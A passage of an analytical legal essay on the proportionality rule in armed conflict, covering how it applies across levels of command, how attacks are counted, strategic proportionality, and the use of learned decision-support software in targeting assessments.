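# Delegating Proportionality Assessments in Targeting to Learned Decision-Support Systems

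## The proportionality rule, the levels of command and the software

The proportionality test, a rule of the law of armed conflict, forbids an attack when the harm that the attacker should expect to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. In an invented example, an enemy brigade directs its part of the front from a command post in a disused warehouse, forty metres from an apartment block with about sixty residents. An air force plans to destroy the post at dusk with one large bomb. Its staff expect the blast to kill everyone in the post and about eleven people in the apartments. The commander may order the strike only if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to the apartment block are not excessive in relation to the military advantage of destroying the post.

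Officers and their lawyers used to assess proportionality with maps, photographs and experience. Much of the material now reaches them through software, some of which has learned from data. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, Human Rights Watch says militaries are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into decisions about whom to target and what force to use, and into the weighing of expected civilian harm.

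### The rule and its three parts

The best-known text of the rule is in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 51(5)(b) includes among them an attack that "may be expected" to incidentally kill or injure civilians, damage their property or do some combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

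Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that would fail the same proportionality test. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that it would fail. The article doesn't specify who must do this, so the duty can apply to the pilot as well as the general.

The Protocol binds only the states that join it. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck surveyed what states do and declare, and concluded that state practice has made the same prohibition a customary rule. On their account, it applies in wars between states and in conflicts that involve armed groups, even if the parties have not joined the Protocol.

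The formula contains three different kinds of task. One is the harm estimate, a forecast of civilian deaths, injuries and damage, which here is eleven dead, some number of wounded and a wrecked building. It depends on physical facts, such as the weapon and the thickness of the walls, and on human ones, such as how many residents are at home at dusk. Armed forces have a partly computerised staff procedure for it, called collateral damage estimation. A forecast of four deaths might mean that four is the likely toll, or that there is a nine-in-ten chance that the block is empty and a one-in-ten chance that forty people are sheltering in it, since 0.1 × 40 = 4. Neither article settles whether a commander may treat those two situations alike.

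The advantage estimate is a forecast of the attack's military gain. The staff expect that losing its command post will leave the brigade without proper orders for two days, and that their own side can cross a river in that time. They may be wrong, because the enemy adapts and may have a second post ready. The gain must also be "concrete and direct". The Protocol does not define the phrase, but it would be hard to argue that a vague hope of disheartening the enemy's government qualifies.

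Judging excessiveness means comparing the two estimates, which have no common unit. A commander must weigh eleven deaths against two days of confusion in an enemy brigade, and the Protocol contains no formula for converting one into the other. Two commanders can agree on both forecasts and still disagree about whether to drop the bomb, and better data would not end that disagreement.

### Why the test looks forward

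Both articles concern forecasts, the harm that "may be expected" and the advantage "anticipated", so anyone who reviews the strike afterwards has to judge it on the information available when the decision was made. The usual test is what a reasonably well-informed commander would have concluded from that information. The phrase "reasonable commander" does not appear in the Protocol. Judges and military lawyers developed the standard, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave it an influential form in its Galić judgment of 2003, when it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected.

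Because the rule concerns expected harm, the actual death toll does not determine whether an order was lawful. Suppose that forty displaced people had moved into the cellar of the apartment block that afternoon, and that no reasonable reconnaissance would have revealed them. Even if the bomb killed them all, the order may still have been lawful. Now suppose that the staff had expected fifty civilian deaths from an attack on a post that the enemy had nearly abandoned, and that the bomb failed to explode. The order was unlawful even though nobody died.

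Software makes the word "available" harder to apply. A database might hold phone signals from the cellar that no analyst sees because the program that sorts intelligence ranked them too low. The air force would then have information that the commander lacked. The drafters of 1977 had no such case in mind, and whether the information counts as available depends on how much checking one thinks a reasonable commander should do.

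### Two neighbouring rules

In its online casebook on the law of war, the ICRC treats proportionality, distinction and precautions as separate requirements, though people often conflate proportionality with the other two.

The principle of distinction determines whether the target is lawful at all. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. The warehouse qualifies by its use, but the apartment block does not, and in case of doubt an attacker must presume that a dwelling is civilian. If the brigade's staff had moved out last week and no other military use remained, the proportionality test would not apply, because attacking an ordinary empty warehouse is unlawful even if it hurts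 no one.

Precautions are meant to reduce the harm. Article 57 requires planners to take all feasible care in choosing weapons and methods, to give warning where circumstances permit, and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose that a smaller bomb at mid-morning, when most residents are at work, would destroy the post just as well and kill about three people. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law of cyber warfare, stresses that an attacker owes precautions whether or not the expected harm is excessive. So even if eleven deaths would pass the proportionality test, the commander must take the mid-morning option if it is feasible. The three expected deaths must still pass the test, and they might fail it if the post has little military value.

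The smaller bomb might require the aircraft to fly lower, within range of enemy missiles. In a situation they discussed, most of the Tallinn experts refused to count the preservation of the attacker's own forces as military advantage. They considered it only in judging which precautions are feasible. On that view, the danger to the pilot can excuse the choice of the larger bomb, but it doesn't affect whether eleven deaths are excessive.

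### Who decides at which level

Many decisions shape the command-post strike before any aircraft takes off. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2020) offers a framework for such decisions and pictures them as an iceberg, with the weapon as the visible tip and most of the choices that matter below the waterline. It sorts these choices into three levels of command that, by its account, most major armed forces accept, although the vocabulary is partly Western.

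At the strategic level, the chief of defence and his staff translate a political aim, such as retaking a lost province, into military objectives. They decide which kinds of target their forces may attack and issue rules of engagement. They may also set a casualty threshold, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher command.

Operational commanders turn those objectives into concrete tasks for the forces in the field. In the example, the operational commander sets the night of the river crossing and decides that the brigade's command network must be out of action by then, so the warehouse goes onto a target list.

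Tactical command directs particular units and weapons. At this level, someone chooses the aircraft, the bomb and the time of the attack, and a pilot turns back because a bus has stopped outside the apartments.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a similar chain. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, authorises action, a strategic commander directs it and a joint force commander carries it out. Striking a target "remains a tactical event", but its effect must serve operational-level objectives. This matters for proportionality because the people closest to the warehouse are often best placed to see who is in the apartments, while those who know about the river crossing, and therefore what the post is worth, are higher up the chain.

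According to *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, guidance, objectives, targets and decisions to use force must respect the proportionality test at all three levels of command. Leaders at the strategic level must also follow a separate rule, jus ad bellum proportionality, which requires a state's whole use of force in self-defence to be proportionate. The Protocol requires legal advisers to be available to commanders "at the appropriate level", but does not specify that level.

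Targeting decisions also do not always stay at the level of command they are assigned to. A tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect. For example, one bomb on an apartment block can end an alliance's support for a war. The 2009 edition of the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* gives the chief of the whole force visibility and control of targeting because of such effects.

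States have also disagreed about how far down the chain of command the legal duties apply. On joining the Protocol, some declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. A contributor to a roundtable in Sanremo rejected that reading because the text contains no such limit (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021). The contributor argued that the duty depends on authority and practical ability, so some precautions will be possible only for a senior commander, but soldiers who carry out an attack may still have to verify, if they can, that they are aiming at a military objective. This view seems to fit Article 57 better, at least for the duty to call off an attack, since the article doesn't limit that duty by rank.

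### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise this work as a repeating process. Doctrines divide the process differently, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several doctrines' versions into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*.

It begins with commanders deciding what the targeting effort is for, in this case a safe crossing of the river. Nobody can assess proportionality yet, because there is no particular attack to assess. But the goal will later be the measure of military advantage, so a careless choice distorts everything that follows.

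Staff then identify targets, build target lists and match weapons to them. The proportionality test is applied mainly at this stage. Analysts confirm that the warehouse is a command post, specialists estimate the harm for each choice of bomb and hour, and planners state how losing the post would affect the brigade. A lawyer advises, and a commander with the authority to approve the strike judges whether the expected harm would be excessive.

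During execution, the crew find the target again and attack it. The proportionality test still applies, because Article 57 obliges them to stop if new facts would make the attack disproportionate. The bus outside the apartments is such a fact. A message that the crossing has been called off is another, because the cancellation lowers the military advantage while the expected harm stays the same.

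The assessment after the strike covers whether the post was destroyed and who died. Its results cannot make the order lawful or unlawful in retrospect, but they inform the next harm estimate and are the closest available measure of how accurate the last one was.

Blanchard and Bruun caution that the phases overlap and loop back on one another. The staff may have days to study the warehouse in deliberate targeting, but only minutes for the same steps in dynamic targeting, which armed forces use for targets that appear too late for the full process. The law of armed conflict also applies to close combat and self-defence under fire, which fall outside the cycle. Belgium entered a reservation on this point to the same NATO doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, because in its opinion the rectangle for the law of armed conflict in one diagram did not extend far enough past the rectangle for self-defence.

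### The software

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, forecasts or recommendations but does not itself fire. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish systems that describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do, though one product may do all three. Early systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand, so an officer who doubted an answer could read the rule behind it. For example, a system might look up a bomb's blast radius and a district's population density, then multiply.

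A learned system gets its behaviour from fitting data or rewards, not only from hand-written rules. Engineers might give it thousands of records of past strikes, each with images taken beforehand and a count of the dead, and adjust its internal numbers until its forecasts match the counts. It may then use parked cars or lit windows to estimate how many people are at home, though no engineer wrote a rule for this. That can make it more accurate than the table of densities, but it also makes its mistakes harder to foresee. Blanchard and Bruun note that users often cannot tell how such a system reached its output, that it needs relevant and complete data that battlefields rarely provide, and that it tends to fail in surroundings unlike those it was built for. A system fitted to strikes on villages, for example, might do badly on an apartment block.

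An autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support system in that, once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it mistakes a delivery van for a command vehicle, it attacks the van, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Legal and policy debate concentrated on autonomous weapons for about a decade. The ICRC's *Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* records that awareness of the broader military uses of AI has grown only in recent years.

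A machine can cross the boundary when people change how they use it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode in which an operator decides to engage and an automatic mode in which the system engages by itself. A decision-support system can cross it without any change to its code if its users approve whatever it recommends. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

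Decision-support systems are already used in targeting. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on reports about Israel's forces since October 2023 to argue that such systems are increasingly used to help identify, select and nominate targets. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that the Maven Smart System helped the United States sustain a high tempo of targeting in its Operation Epic Fury. The systems' role at higher levels of command is less clear. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that help with the overarching goals of targeting was still more aspiration than fact, although war games that use AI may influence those goals indirectly.

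For the strike on the command post, software might produce any of these outputs:

| Output | What the staff see | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Antennas and military vehicles at the warehouse | Distinction; the proportionality test only indirectly |
| Ranked target | The post stands fourth on a list of ninety | The advantage estimate, if the ranking reflects military value |
| Harm estimate | Eleven civilian deaths at dusk, three at mid-morning | The harm estimate |
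| Recommended course of action | Smaller bomb, ten in the morning, approach from the north | Precautions, both estimates and often a hidden comparison of them |
| Verdict | "Proportionate" | The whole test, including the excessiveness judgement |

A recommendation can have much the same effect as a verdict on proportionality, but it attracts less attention and alarm. Suppose one plan would kill three civilians and leave the targeted post half working, while another would kill eleven and destroy it. To rank either plan first, the software needs a rate at which it trades civilian deaths against military gain. Either a programmer chose that rate or the system acquired it in training, and the commander who reads "recommended" may never learn that it exists. Delegation here therefore means letting a system's output settle part of the proportionality test, whether or not a person formally approves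 that output.

The first question this raises is whether the test varies by level of command. The wording of Articles 51 and 57 is the same for a pilot and a chief of defence, but eleven deaths may look excessive when weighed against one night's river crossing and acceptable when weighed against the recovery of a province. The second question is which parts of the test a commander can delegate to a learned system. Investigators can compare a harm estimate with the harm the bomb caused. They can compare an advantage estimate with later events only roughly, because nobody sees how the brigade would have fought with its command post intact. They have no measurement to compare with the excessiveness judgement.

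## What the law counts as one attack

The proportionality test applies to an attack, so its result depends partly on where one attack ends and the next begins. Under Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I*, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, and defensive acts count as well as offensive ones. A single rifle shot fits that definition, and on a broad reading, a week of bombing does too. The Protocol has no rule for dividing a night's fighting into separate attacks.

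The level of command matters legally mostly because it affects how much of an operation is assessed as one attack. The crew over the warehouse sees one bomb and one apartment block, while the operational commander sees a river crossing and the bomb as one of several preparations for it. Suppose the air force will also hit a radio mast in a village that night, with two expected civilian deaths, and a fuel depot beside a bus garage, with seven. With the eleven expected deaths in the apartments, the total is twenty. The staff could assess the strikes as three attacks or as one, and might reach different conclusions from the same facts.

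### The attack as a whole

Several states, including Belgium, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, addressed the point when they ratified the Protocol, at least for the advantage estimate. Under the United Kingdom's 1998 declaration, which is typical, military advantage means what the attacker expects to gain from "the attack considered as a whole", not just from separate pieces of it.

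The bombing before the Normandy landings of 1944 shows why a state might want this reading. The Allies also bombed around Calais, partly so that the Germans would expect the landing there. Judging one of those raids by the battery or bridge it destroyed would have missed much of the gain, which was keeping German divisions in the wrong place. The river crossing is similar if it can succeed only when the command post, the mast and the depot are all out of action. Each strike alone then achieves very little, and a commander who had to justify each one separately might be unable to order any of them.

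The declarations don't define the whole. An air force general could take it to mean the night's strikes, and a defence minister the campaign for the province. But under Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats as a single objective several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a town or a similar concentration of civilians. An attacker may not shell a whole district because it contains three separate barracks. Commanders may still plan three precise strikes together, but the provision suggests that attackers cannot decide for themselves what counts as one target or one attack.

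### "Overall" and "relatively close"

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes some disproportionate attacks in wars between states a war crime. It adds "clearly" and "overall" to the Protocol's wording, so the harm must be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The attacker must also know that such harm will follow. An attack can therefore violate the Protocol without being a crime under the Statute, and an acquittal would not prove that the attack was lawful.

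"Clearly" limits punishment to plain cases. "Overall" is harder to interpret because it might seem to let a commander count advantages from the whole war. In a footnote to the Elements of Crimes, a guide for the court's judges, the member states later explained that the advantage "may or may not be temporally or geographically related" to the target. The ICRC had argued during the negotiations that "overall" was redundant because the Protocol already covered long-term or distant gains. On that reading, the word lets a commander count later or more distant effects of one attack, but not combine several attacks into one. If destroying the command post in the warehouse helps troops cross a river forty kilometres away, the commander may count that gain, but the bombing is still a single attack.

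The ICRC's 1987 *Commentary* on the Protocol looks stricter. It says that a "concrete and direct" advantage should be "substantial and relatively close", and that commanders should disregard gains that are hardly perceptible or "would only appear in the long term". Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, cite this passage and the *Commentary*'s remark that the rule "is not concerned with strategic objectives" to argue that the test for particular attacks should exclude a war's larger aims.

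The two positions are compatible if when a gain begins is treated separately from how long it lasts. The gain from a river crossing tomorrow night is close even if the ground on the other side stays useful for months, but the hoped-for gain of a hundred such nights bringing the enemy government to negotiate is not close. Many cases lie in between, such as a strike on a factory whose shells would reach the front in half a year. The *Commentary* offers no measure for these cases, and it isn't legally binding, though courts and military lawyers consult it as an authoritative guide to the treaty.

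### Whether harm must widen with advantage

The declarations about the attack as a whole mention only the advantage. Taken literally, they would let a commander weigh the value of the entire crossing against the deaths from one strike, and then do the same for the next. Suppose the commander thinks the crossing would justify at most twelve civilian deaths, and three strikes would kill eleven, two and seven civilians. Each strike passes when weighed separately against the crossing, but together they kill twenty, which is more than the commander thinks the crossing justifies. A plan with *n* strikes could cause up to *n* times the harm that its purpose justifies, and the attacker could raise the limit by dividing the plan into more strikes.

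That is a strong reason to use the same unit for both estimates, and the Protocol's wording supports it. Article 51 uses the same term, "an attack", for both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage. The British military manual of 2004, in a passage that Bohrer and Osiel cite, calls for considering "the effect of the whole attack", which seems to include the effect on civilians. They also quote Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, who says the rule concerns the consequences of "individual or related operations". A defender of the literal reading could reply that states could have mentioned harm in their declarations but did not. That omission seems a weak basis for letting one river crossing justify three separate sets of deaths, but no provision of the treaty expressly rules out the literal reading.

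Matching the units can hide a strike that would not be justified on its own. Suppose the commander thinks that the crossing would justify twenty-five deaths, so the three strikes, which would kill twenty, pass as a whole. Intelligence then shows that the enemy has emptied the fuel depot. The total is still within the limit, but seven people would now die for nothing. The British manual covers this case by adding that looking at the whole attack does not excuse "an entirely gratuitous and unnecessary action" within it. The problem is worse if the depot still holds a fifth of its fuel, because destroying it would not be gratuitous, and a commander who looked only at the total would never ask whether that fifth was worth seven lives.

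So the commander has to ask what each strike adds, as well as how much civilian harm the whole operation would cause. Asking only what each strike adds isn't enough. If the crossing depends on all three strikes, leaving out any one would lose it, so each strike would be credited with the whole crossing, which would again be counted three times.

Counting several strikes as one attack also raises the question of how to treat people who have already died, which the Protocol doesn't resolve. Suppose the bombs on the command post and the mast kill thirty people instead of thirteen, the depot turns out to be full, and the aircraft sent to bomb it is on its way. If the three strikes are one attack, its expected toll is now thirty-seven, and Article 57 seems to require the commander to call off the depot strike. If the depot is a separate attack, the commander compares seven expected deaths with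 a crossing that is now almost possible, and may well proceed. The article concerns harm that "may be expected", which favours counting only future harm. But then the operation ends with a toll that nobody would have approved at the start.

A decision-support system can hide the mismatch if it forecasts deaths for each strike but takes its military-value scores from the campaign plan. Every line of its target list then compares a small harm with a large advantage. The staff would see eleven forecast deaths next to a high score, with no sign that the same crossing had already been used to justify the strikes on the mast and the depot.

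### Thirteen attacks, eight or five

In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, examines what counts as one attack when the weapon is autonomous. Participants in the debate over these weapons often insist that a human commander must make the legal judgements for each individual attack. Kwik observes that the consequences of this demand differ drastically depending on what counts as an attack. If each shot is an attack, the demand rules out autonomous weapons altogether, since they exist to fire without a person deciding on every shot. If each activation is an attack, a commander could switch the weapon on and let it engage targets for a long time under a single assessment. Kwik regards both readings as inconsistent with the principles and practice of targeting.

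Kwik (Asser Institute, 2024) illustrates his argument with a hypothetical day. At noon, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three in the afternoon, the commander deploys the same weapon against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Kwik arranges the possible units of attack on a spectrum, from a single shot to everything that shares a "signature", a characteristic by which the weapon recognises its targets. He gives the counts of 13, 8 and 5 below, and the others follow from the definitions.

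| Unit | What belongs to one attack | Attacks that day |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | One shot | 13 |
| Single target | All shots at the same target | 8 |
| Group | A burst of shots at a small group of targets | 2, if each set of four tanks is a group |
| Signature | All shots at targets with a shared characteristic | 1, if the characteristic is "enemy tank" |
| Kwik's method | Engagements close together in time and space | 5 |

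The Institute does not explain how Kwik reaches five. Most likely, the platoon counts as one attack because its four tanks were together and the weapon engaged them in one go, while the four tanks in the city count as four attacks because they stood on different roads.

Nearness matters because a single assessment is only as good as the facts it covers. A commander who looks at the platoon at noon can see roughly which civilians are near all four tanks. That observation doesn't cover a crossroads on the other side of the city, and by three o'clock it may be out of date even for the original field. Suppose three of the tanks in the city stand on empty roads and the fourth is next to a market, where the staff expect nine civilian deaths. A commander who assesses the four strikes as one attack weighs nine deaths against four tanks. Assessing them separately shows that one strike is expected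 to kill nine civilians to destroy a single tank, and the commander should consider that strike carefully.

Kwik's method also determines how often the commander must check, because the duty to verify the target and the duty to cancel apply to each attack. Five attacks therefore require five checks, whereas counting by activation would require two. He sets no fixed limit in metres or minutes because the limit depends on context. An hour may change little in a desert but a lot in a street where a school has just let out.

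He writes about weapons that fire by themselves, but staff who use a decision-support system face the same choice when they decide what one row on a target list stands for. His answer is also hard to reconcile with the idea of the attack as a whole. The warehouse, the mast and the depot may be twenty kilometres apart, so by nearness they are three attacks, yet the crossing is the reason for all of them. Grouping harm by nearness while judging advantage from the whole operation would bring back the mismatch. A more careful solution would be to assess each strike separately for verification and cancellation, and to assess the operation's total harm as well. The Protocol allows a commander to do both but does not clearly require it.

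### A different test at each level

Bohrer and Osiel go further and argue that proportionality itself requires different things of strategic, operational and tactical commanders. They write about force protection, the effort to keep one's own soldiers alive, which often puts civilians in more danger. They pose three cases from one imagined war.

- An enemy has long been attacking a state's border patrols and planting roadside bombs near its bases. After one bomb causes heavy casualties, the state launches a large campaign to deter further attacks. It aims only at military targets, but will probably harm more civilians than the enemy has harmed people on the state's side. This is the strategic case.
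- The enemy captures a soldier and holds her in a house where an elderly couple are trapped by the fighting. Her company could rescue her, but the couple would probably die in the crossfire. Here the decision is tactical.
- A division commander has orders to take a town that contains both enemy fighters and civilians. Bombing from the air would spare the division's soldiers, and going from house to house would spare more of the residents. This decision belongs to the operational level.

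Three camps had been arguing about how much soldiers' safety should count. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, put a state's own civilians first, its soldiers second and foreign civilians outside its control third. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer almost always put the foreign civilians ahead of the soldiers. David Luban, a philosopher of law, values both equally, so soldiers may not reduce their own risk by shifting a greater risk to civilians. Each camp assumed its answer held for all ranks. Bohrer and Osiel reply that each answer is roughly right at one level and wrong at the other two.

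They place Luban's argument at the operational level, where a division commander has the time, staff and overview to estimate the risks to both sides, as Luban demands. But they reject his fixed exchange rate, because a soldier's military worth changes with the situation. A platoon that the army needs for another battle tomorrow is worth more to it than one with nothing further to do. They doubt that anyone would insist on one life for one if the only way to save the army's chief of staff from assassination were a strike that would kill two civilians. Sparing soldiers may also protect civilians elsewhere. In one of their examples, the enemy is firing mortars from a neighbourhood into a town across the border, and the slower ground assault leaves the town's people under fire for longer.

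Under their rule for this level, soldiers must always accept some non-trivial risk for the sake of civilians, but how much depends on the target, the urgency and the technology. A commander who always puts the soldiers first breaks the law. In the town assault, the commander may choose the bombers if the circumstances support it, but not routinely.

The law on this point is less settled than their rule suggests. Bohrer and Osiel count a soldier's usefulness as part of the military advantage, and they note that the manuals of the United States, Ecuador, Australia and New Zealand allow force protection to be considered in the assessment. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* refused to count force protection as military advantage. The 2004 British manual says instead that proportionality "does not itself require the attacker to accept increased risk". Bohrer and Osiel call this a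 reversal of Britain's earlier position.

For tactical decisions they prefer Margalit and Walzer's approach. A soldier in a firefight doesn't know what the wider attack is meant to achieve, has seconds to decide, and tends to overrate both the importance of the moment and the value of staying alive. Asking that soldier for a balanced judgement would be unfair and would probably get civilians killed. They propose instead that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, including orders to inflict blatantly disproportionate harm. Otherwise, within the freedom their orders leave, soldiers must protect civilians as far as they can without taking suicidal risks or defeating the mission and their superiors' instructions. In the case of the captured soldier, if the company is ordered to go in and the order is not blatantly unlawful, the soldiers must take the route and accept the danger that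 give the couple the best chance. The company doesn't itself work out how many civilian lives a comrade is worth.

At the strategic level, Bohrer and Osiel apply jus ad bellum proportionality, which they read as a test of whether the scale of the response fits the threat. It does not require leaders to forecast foreign civilian deaths across a whole war, partly because the total depends on what the enemy does. The legal scholars Lubell and Cohen argue that the war's overall harm cannot be left out. Every operation within the war, including the first, must still pass the ordinary proportionality test.

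Force protection matters at this level because soldiers' deaths affect public support. Leaders violate the requirement if they choose an air campaign that is more violent than a ground campaign would be, only because dead soldiers would reduce their support at home. They may choose the air campaign if it is no larger in scale, even if it harms more civilians, provided that each operation within it is proportionate. If the enemy's strategy is to kill soldiers until the public gives up, that strategy becomes part of the threat, so the state may use more firepower to defeat it. That is where Kasher and Yadlin's priorities fit, in their view. In the border case, the state could therefore respond to the whole pattern of attacks, and much would depend on whether the enemy was using casualties to break the public's will.

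### One rule for every rank

A simpler reading of the same material is that one rule applies at every level of command, because the Protocol does not mention rank. The unit, the facts a person knows and the choices within that person's power differ between levels. On this reading, the commander of the captured soldier's company and the division commander face the same question, but a reasonable company commander has less information and fewer options.

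Bohrer and Osiel's strategic case doesn't count against this, because they switch there to jus ad bellum proportionality, which is a separate rule. Only their contrast between the operational and tactical levels bears on whether the proportionality test for attacks changes.

Much of that contrast concerns who is to blame. A private who follows an order that later proves disproportionate may escape punishment because the illegality was not manifest, but the attack was still disproportionate and whoever planned it still broke the rule. Everything Bohrer and Osiel observe about fear, haste and narrow views at the front can justify giving soldiers simpler instructions and some protection from prosecution without changing the test. This seems the better reading of the treaty, though theirs has a practical attraction because a frightened young soldier can follow the instruction "protect civilians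 as far as you can".

Bohrer and Osiel's best evidence from practice is a case from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. A pilot fired at a railway bridge and hit a civilian train, then came back for a second attempt and hit both the bridge and the train. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the pilot had been reckless, and its members disagreed about the second strike. They never weighed the value of the bridge against the expected civilian deaths. Bohrer and Osiel think the committee applied the tactical version of the test, in which the only issue is whether the pilot did what he reasonably could to spare civilians. But other lawyers have explained the same reasoning by the rule of distinction, or by criminal law's requirement of a guilty mind. Because the case fits all of these accounts, it is weak evidence for any one of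 them over the others.

It also shows the problem of deciding what counts as one attack. If the two passes were two attacks, someone had to make a fresh estimate before the second that accounted for the train now known to be there. If they were one attack on one bridge, the pilot still had a duty to stop once the harm became excessive, but the question was whether the existing plan was still proportionate.

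Lawyers disagree about the pilot's role in assessing proportionality. Bohrer and Osiel report one view that pilots cannot make the assessment at all, because they may not know the purpose of the wider attack, and another that each bomb is an attack the pilot must judge. The Israeli Air Force had a regulation that did not depend on either view. The lead pilot of a formation could abort a strike because of excessive civilian harm, and commanders watching on a screen could not then order him to bomb. The commanders could also abort a strike that he thought acceptable, so neither the pilot nor the commanders had to rely wholly on the other's judgment.

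The dispute affects what a decision-support system's output means when it is used at a level other than the one it was produced for. If the test is the same at every level, an assessment can in principle be passed between levels along with the facts and the unit of attack it was based on. Van den Boogaard, another scholar of the rule, maintains that commanders at all levels need both the harm estimate and the advantage estimate. If Bohrer and Osiel are right, the soldier at the house still has to ask whether anything more can be done for the couple inside, even after an operational verdict of "proportionate".

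### How far the legal sources reach

The treaties exclude vague and distant gains, but they do not define how large "the whole" is, and even the states that declared most about it wrote only one sentence each. The United States and Israel, whose air forces account for many of the modern examples, have ratified neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute, so for them the question falls under customary law, which defines the unit no more clearly.

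Investigators have tended to examine procedure instead. In a 2006 letter, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court explained why he would not open an investigation into the invasion of Iraq. On British conduct, he cited prepared target lists, constant access to legal advice, "detailed computer modeling" in the assessment of targets, and a British figure that nearly 85 per cent of the weapons released by British aircraft were precision-guided. As Bohrer and Osiel point out, states can agree on good procedure more easily than on how many deaths are too many.

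They object that a careful procedure can apply a bad standard. If a manual overvalues soldiers' lives, officers who follow it carefully will kill too many civilians. The same objection applies to the computer model in the prosecutor's list. The British ran one, which is evidence that they took care over their targets, but not of which deaths the model added together or which military advantage anyone weighed against them.

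## Proportionality at the strategic level

Even on the broadest reading of "the attack as a whole", the proportionality test covers an operation, not the war. Suppose a campaign to retake a province takes 400 strikes, each with three expected civilian deaths, and every strike passes the test. The campaign will probably kill about 1,200 civilians, but no commander who applied the test had to consider whether retaking the province justified those deaths.

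A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all, but many lawyers apply it only to the decision to start fighting. Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, argue that the overall death toll can therefore go unregulated under both bodies of law, and they propose a further principle to regulate it. The size of the gap depends on what the law of self-defence already requires, which lawyers dispute.

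### The attack suffered or the defence needed

The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. Customary international law requires the defence to be necessary and proportionate. The Charter doesn't state either requirement, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has confirmed both several times.

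Necessity concerns whether the state could have protected itself without force, for instance by negotiating or imposing sanctions. Roscini (2026) writes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (*International Law Studies*) that the state need not have tried these first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Jus ad bellum proportionality limits the force the state then uses, and there are two main views of how to measure it.

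On one view, the response must be proportionate to the attack suffered. The ICJ's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment gives this view some support. A mine laid by an unidentified party had badly damaged an American warship without killing anyone. The United States responded with an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft, and the court found the operation disproportionate.

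The other view compares the response with what the state needs to do to end the attack. Roscini prefers this view, as he says most scholars do, because the first could leave a state unable to defend itself. If fifty soldiers seize a mountain pass almost without bloodshed, the defender may need a brigade to get it back. He still counts the relative size of the response as evidence, since a response far larger than the attack suggests that the state is punishing its enemy rather than defending itself.

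That leaves open when an attack has ended. On a narrow reading, the defender may only halt and repel the attack, so the army must stop once it has retaken the province. On a wider reading, the army may go on to destroy the forces gathering for another invasion. Lubell and Cohen accept the wider reading when the attack belongs to a campaign that is set to continue.

They also complain that lawyers who ask whether a state used more force than it needed are asking about necessity, not proportionality. In their example, shooting is the only way a police officer can stop a driver who has committed a traffic offence. The shot is necessary but still grossly disproportionate. David Kretzmer, an Israeli legal scholar, instead concluded that proportionality in self-defence is purely a question of whether the state needed the force it used for a legitimate end.

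Michael Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, argues that a defending state must choose the least harmful feasible way of stopping the attack, but that civilian harm has no other direct bearing on the self-defence test. Suppose one plan to drive out the invader would kill 1,000 civilians and another would kill 3,000. Under Schmitt's test, the state must choose the first plan if it is feasible. If only the second would work, the 3,000 deaths raise no further objection under self-defence law. Chris O'Meara, whom Roscini cites with approval, would also ask whether the total harm is excessive in relation to the defensive purpose, so the deaths might still rule the plan out.

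### Whether the limit lasts through the war

Yoram Dinstein, a leading authority on self-defence, wrote that once war is raging a state may go on to destroy the enemy's army "regardless of the condition of proportionality". *Evaluating Israel's Strikes in Iran* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) makes a related argument that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least April 2024, so lawyers should judge Israel's later strikes mainly under the rules on how to fight. It adds that the conflict arguably began with the 1979 revolution. If so, a state could rely on a decades-old conflict to avoid most questions about whether a new campaign was proportionate.

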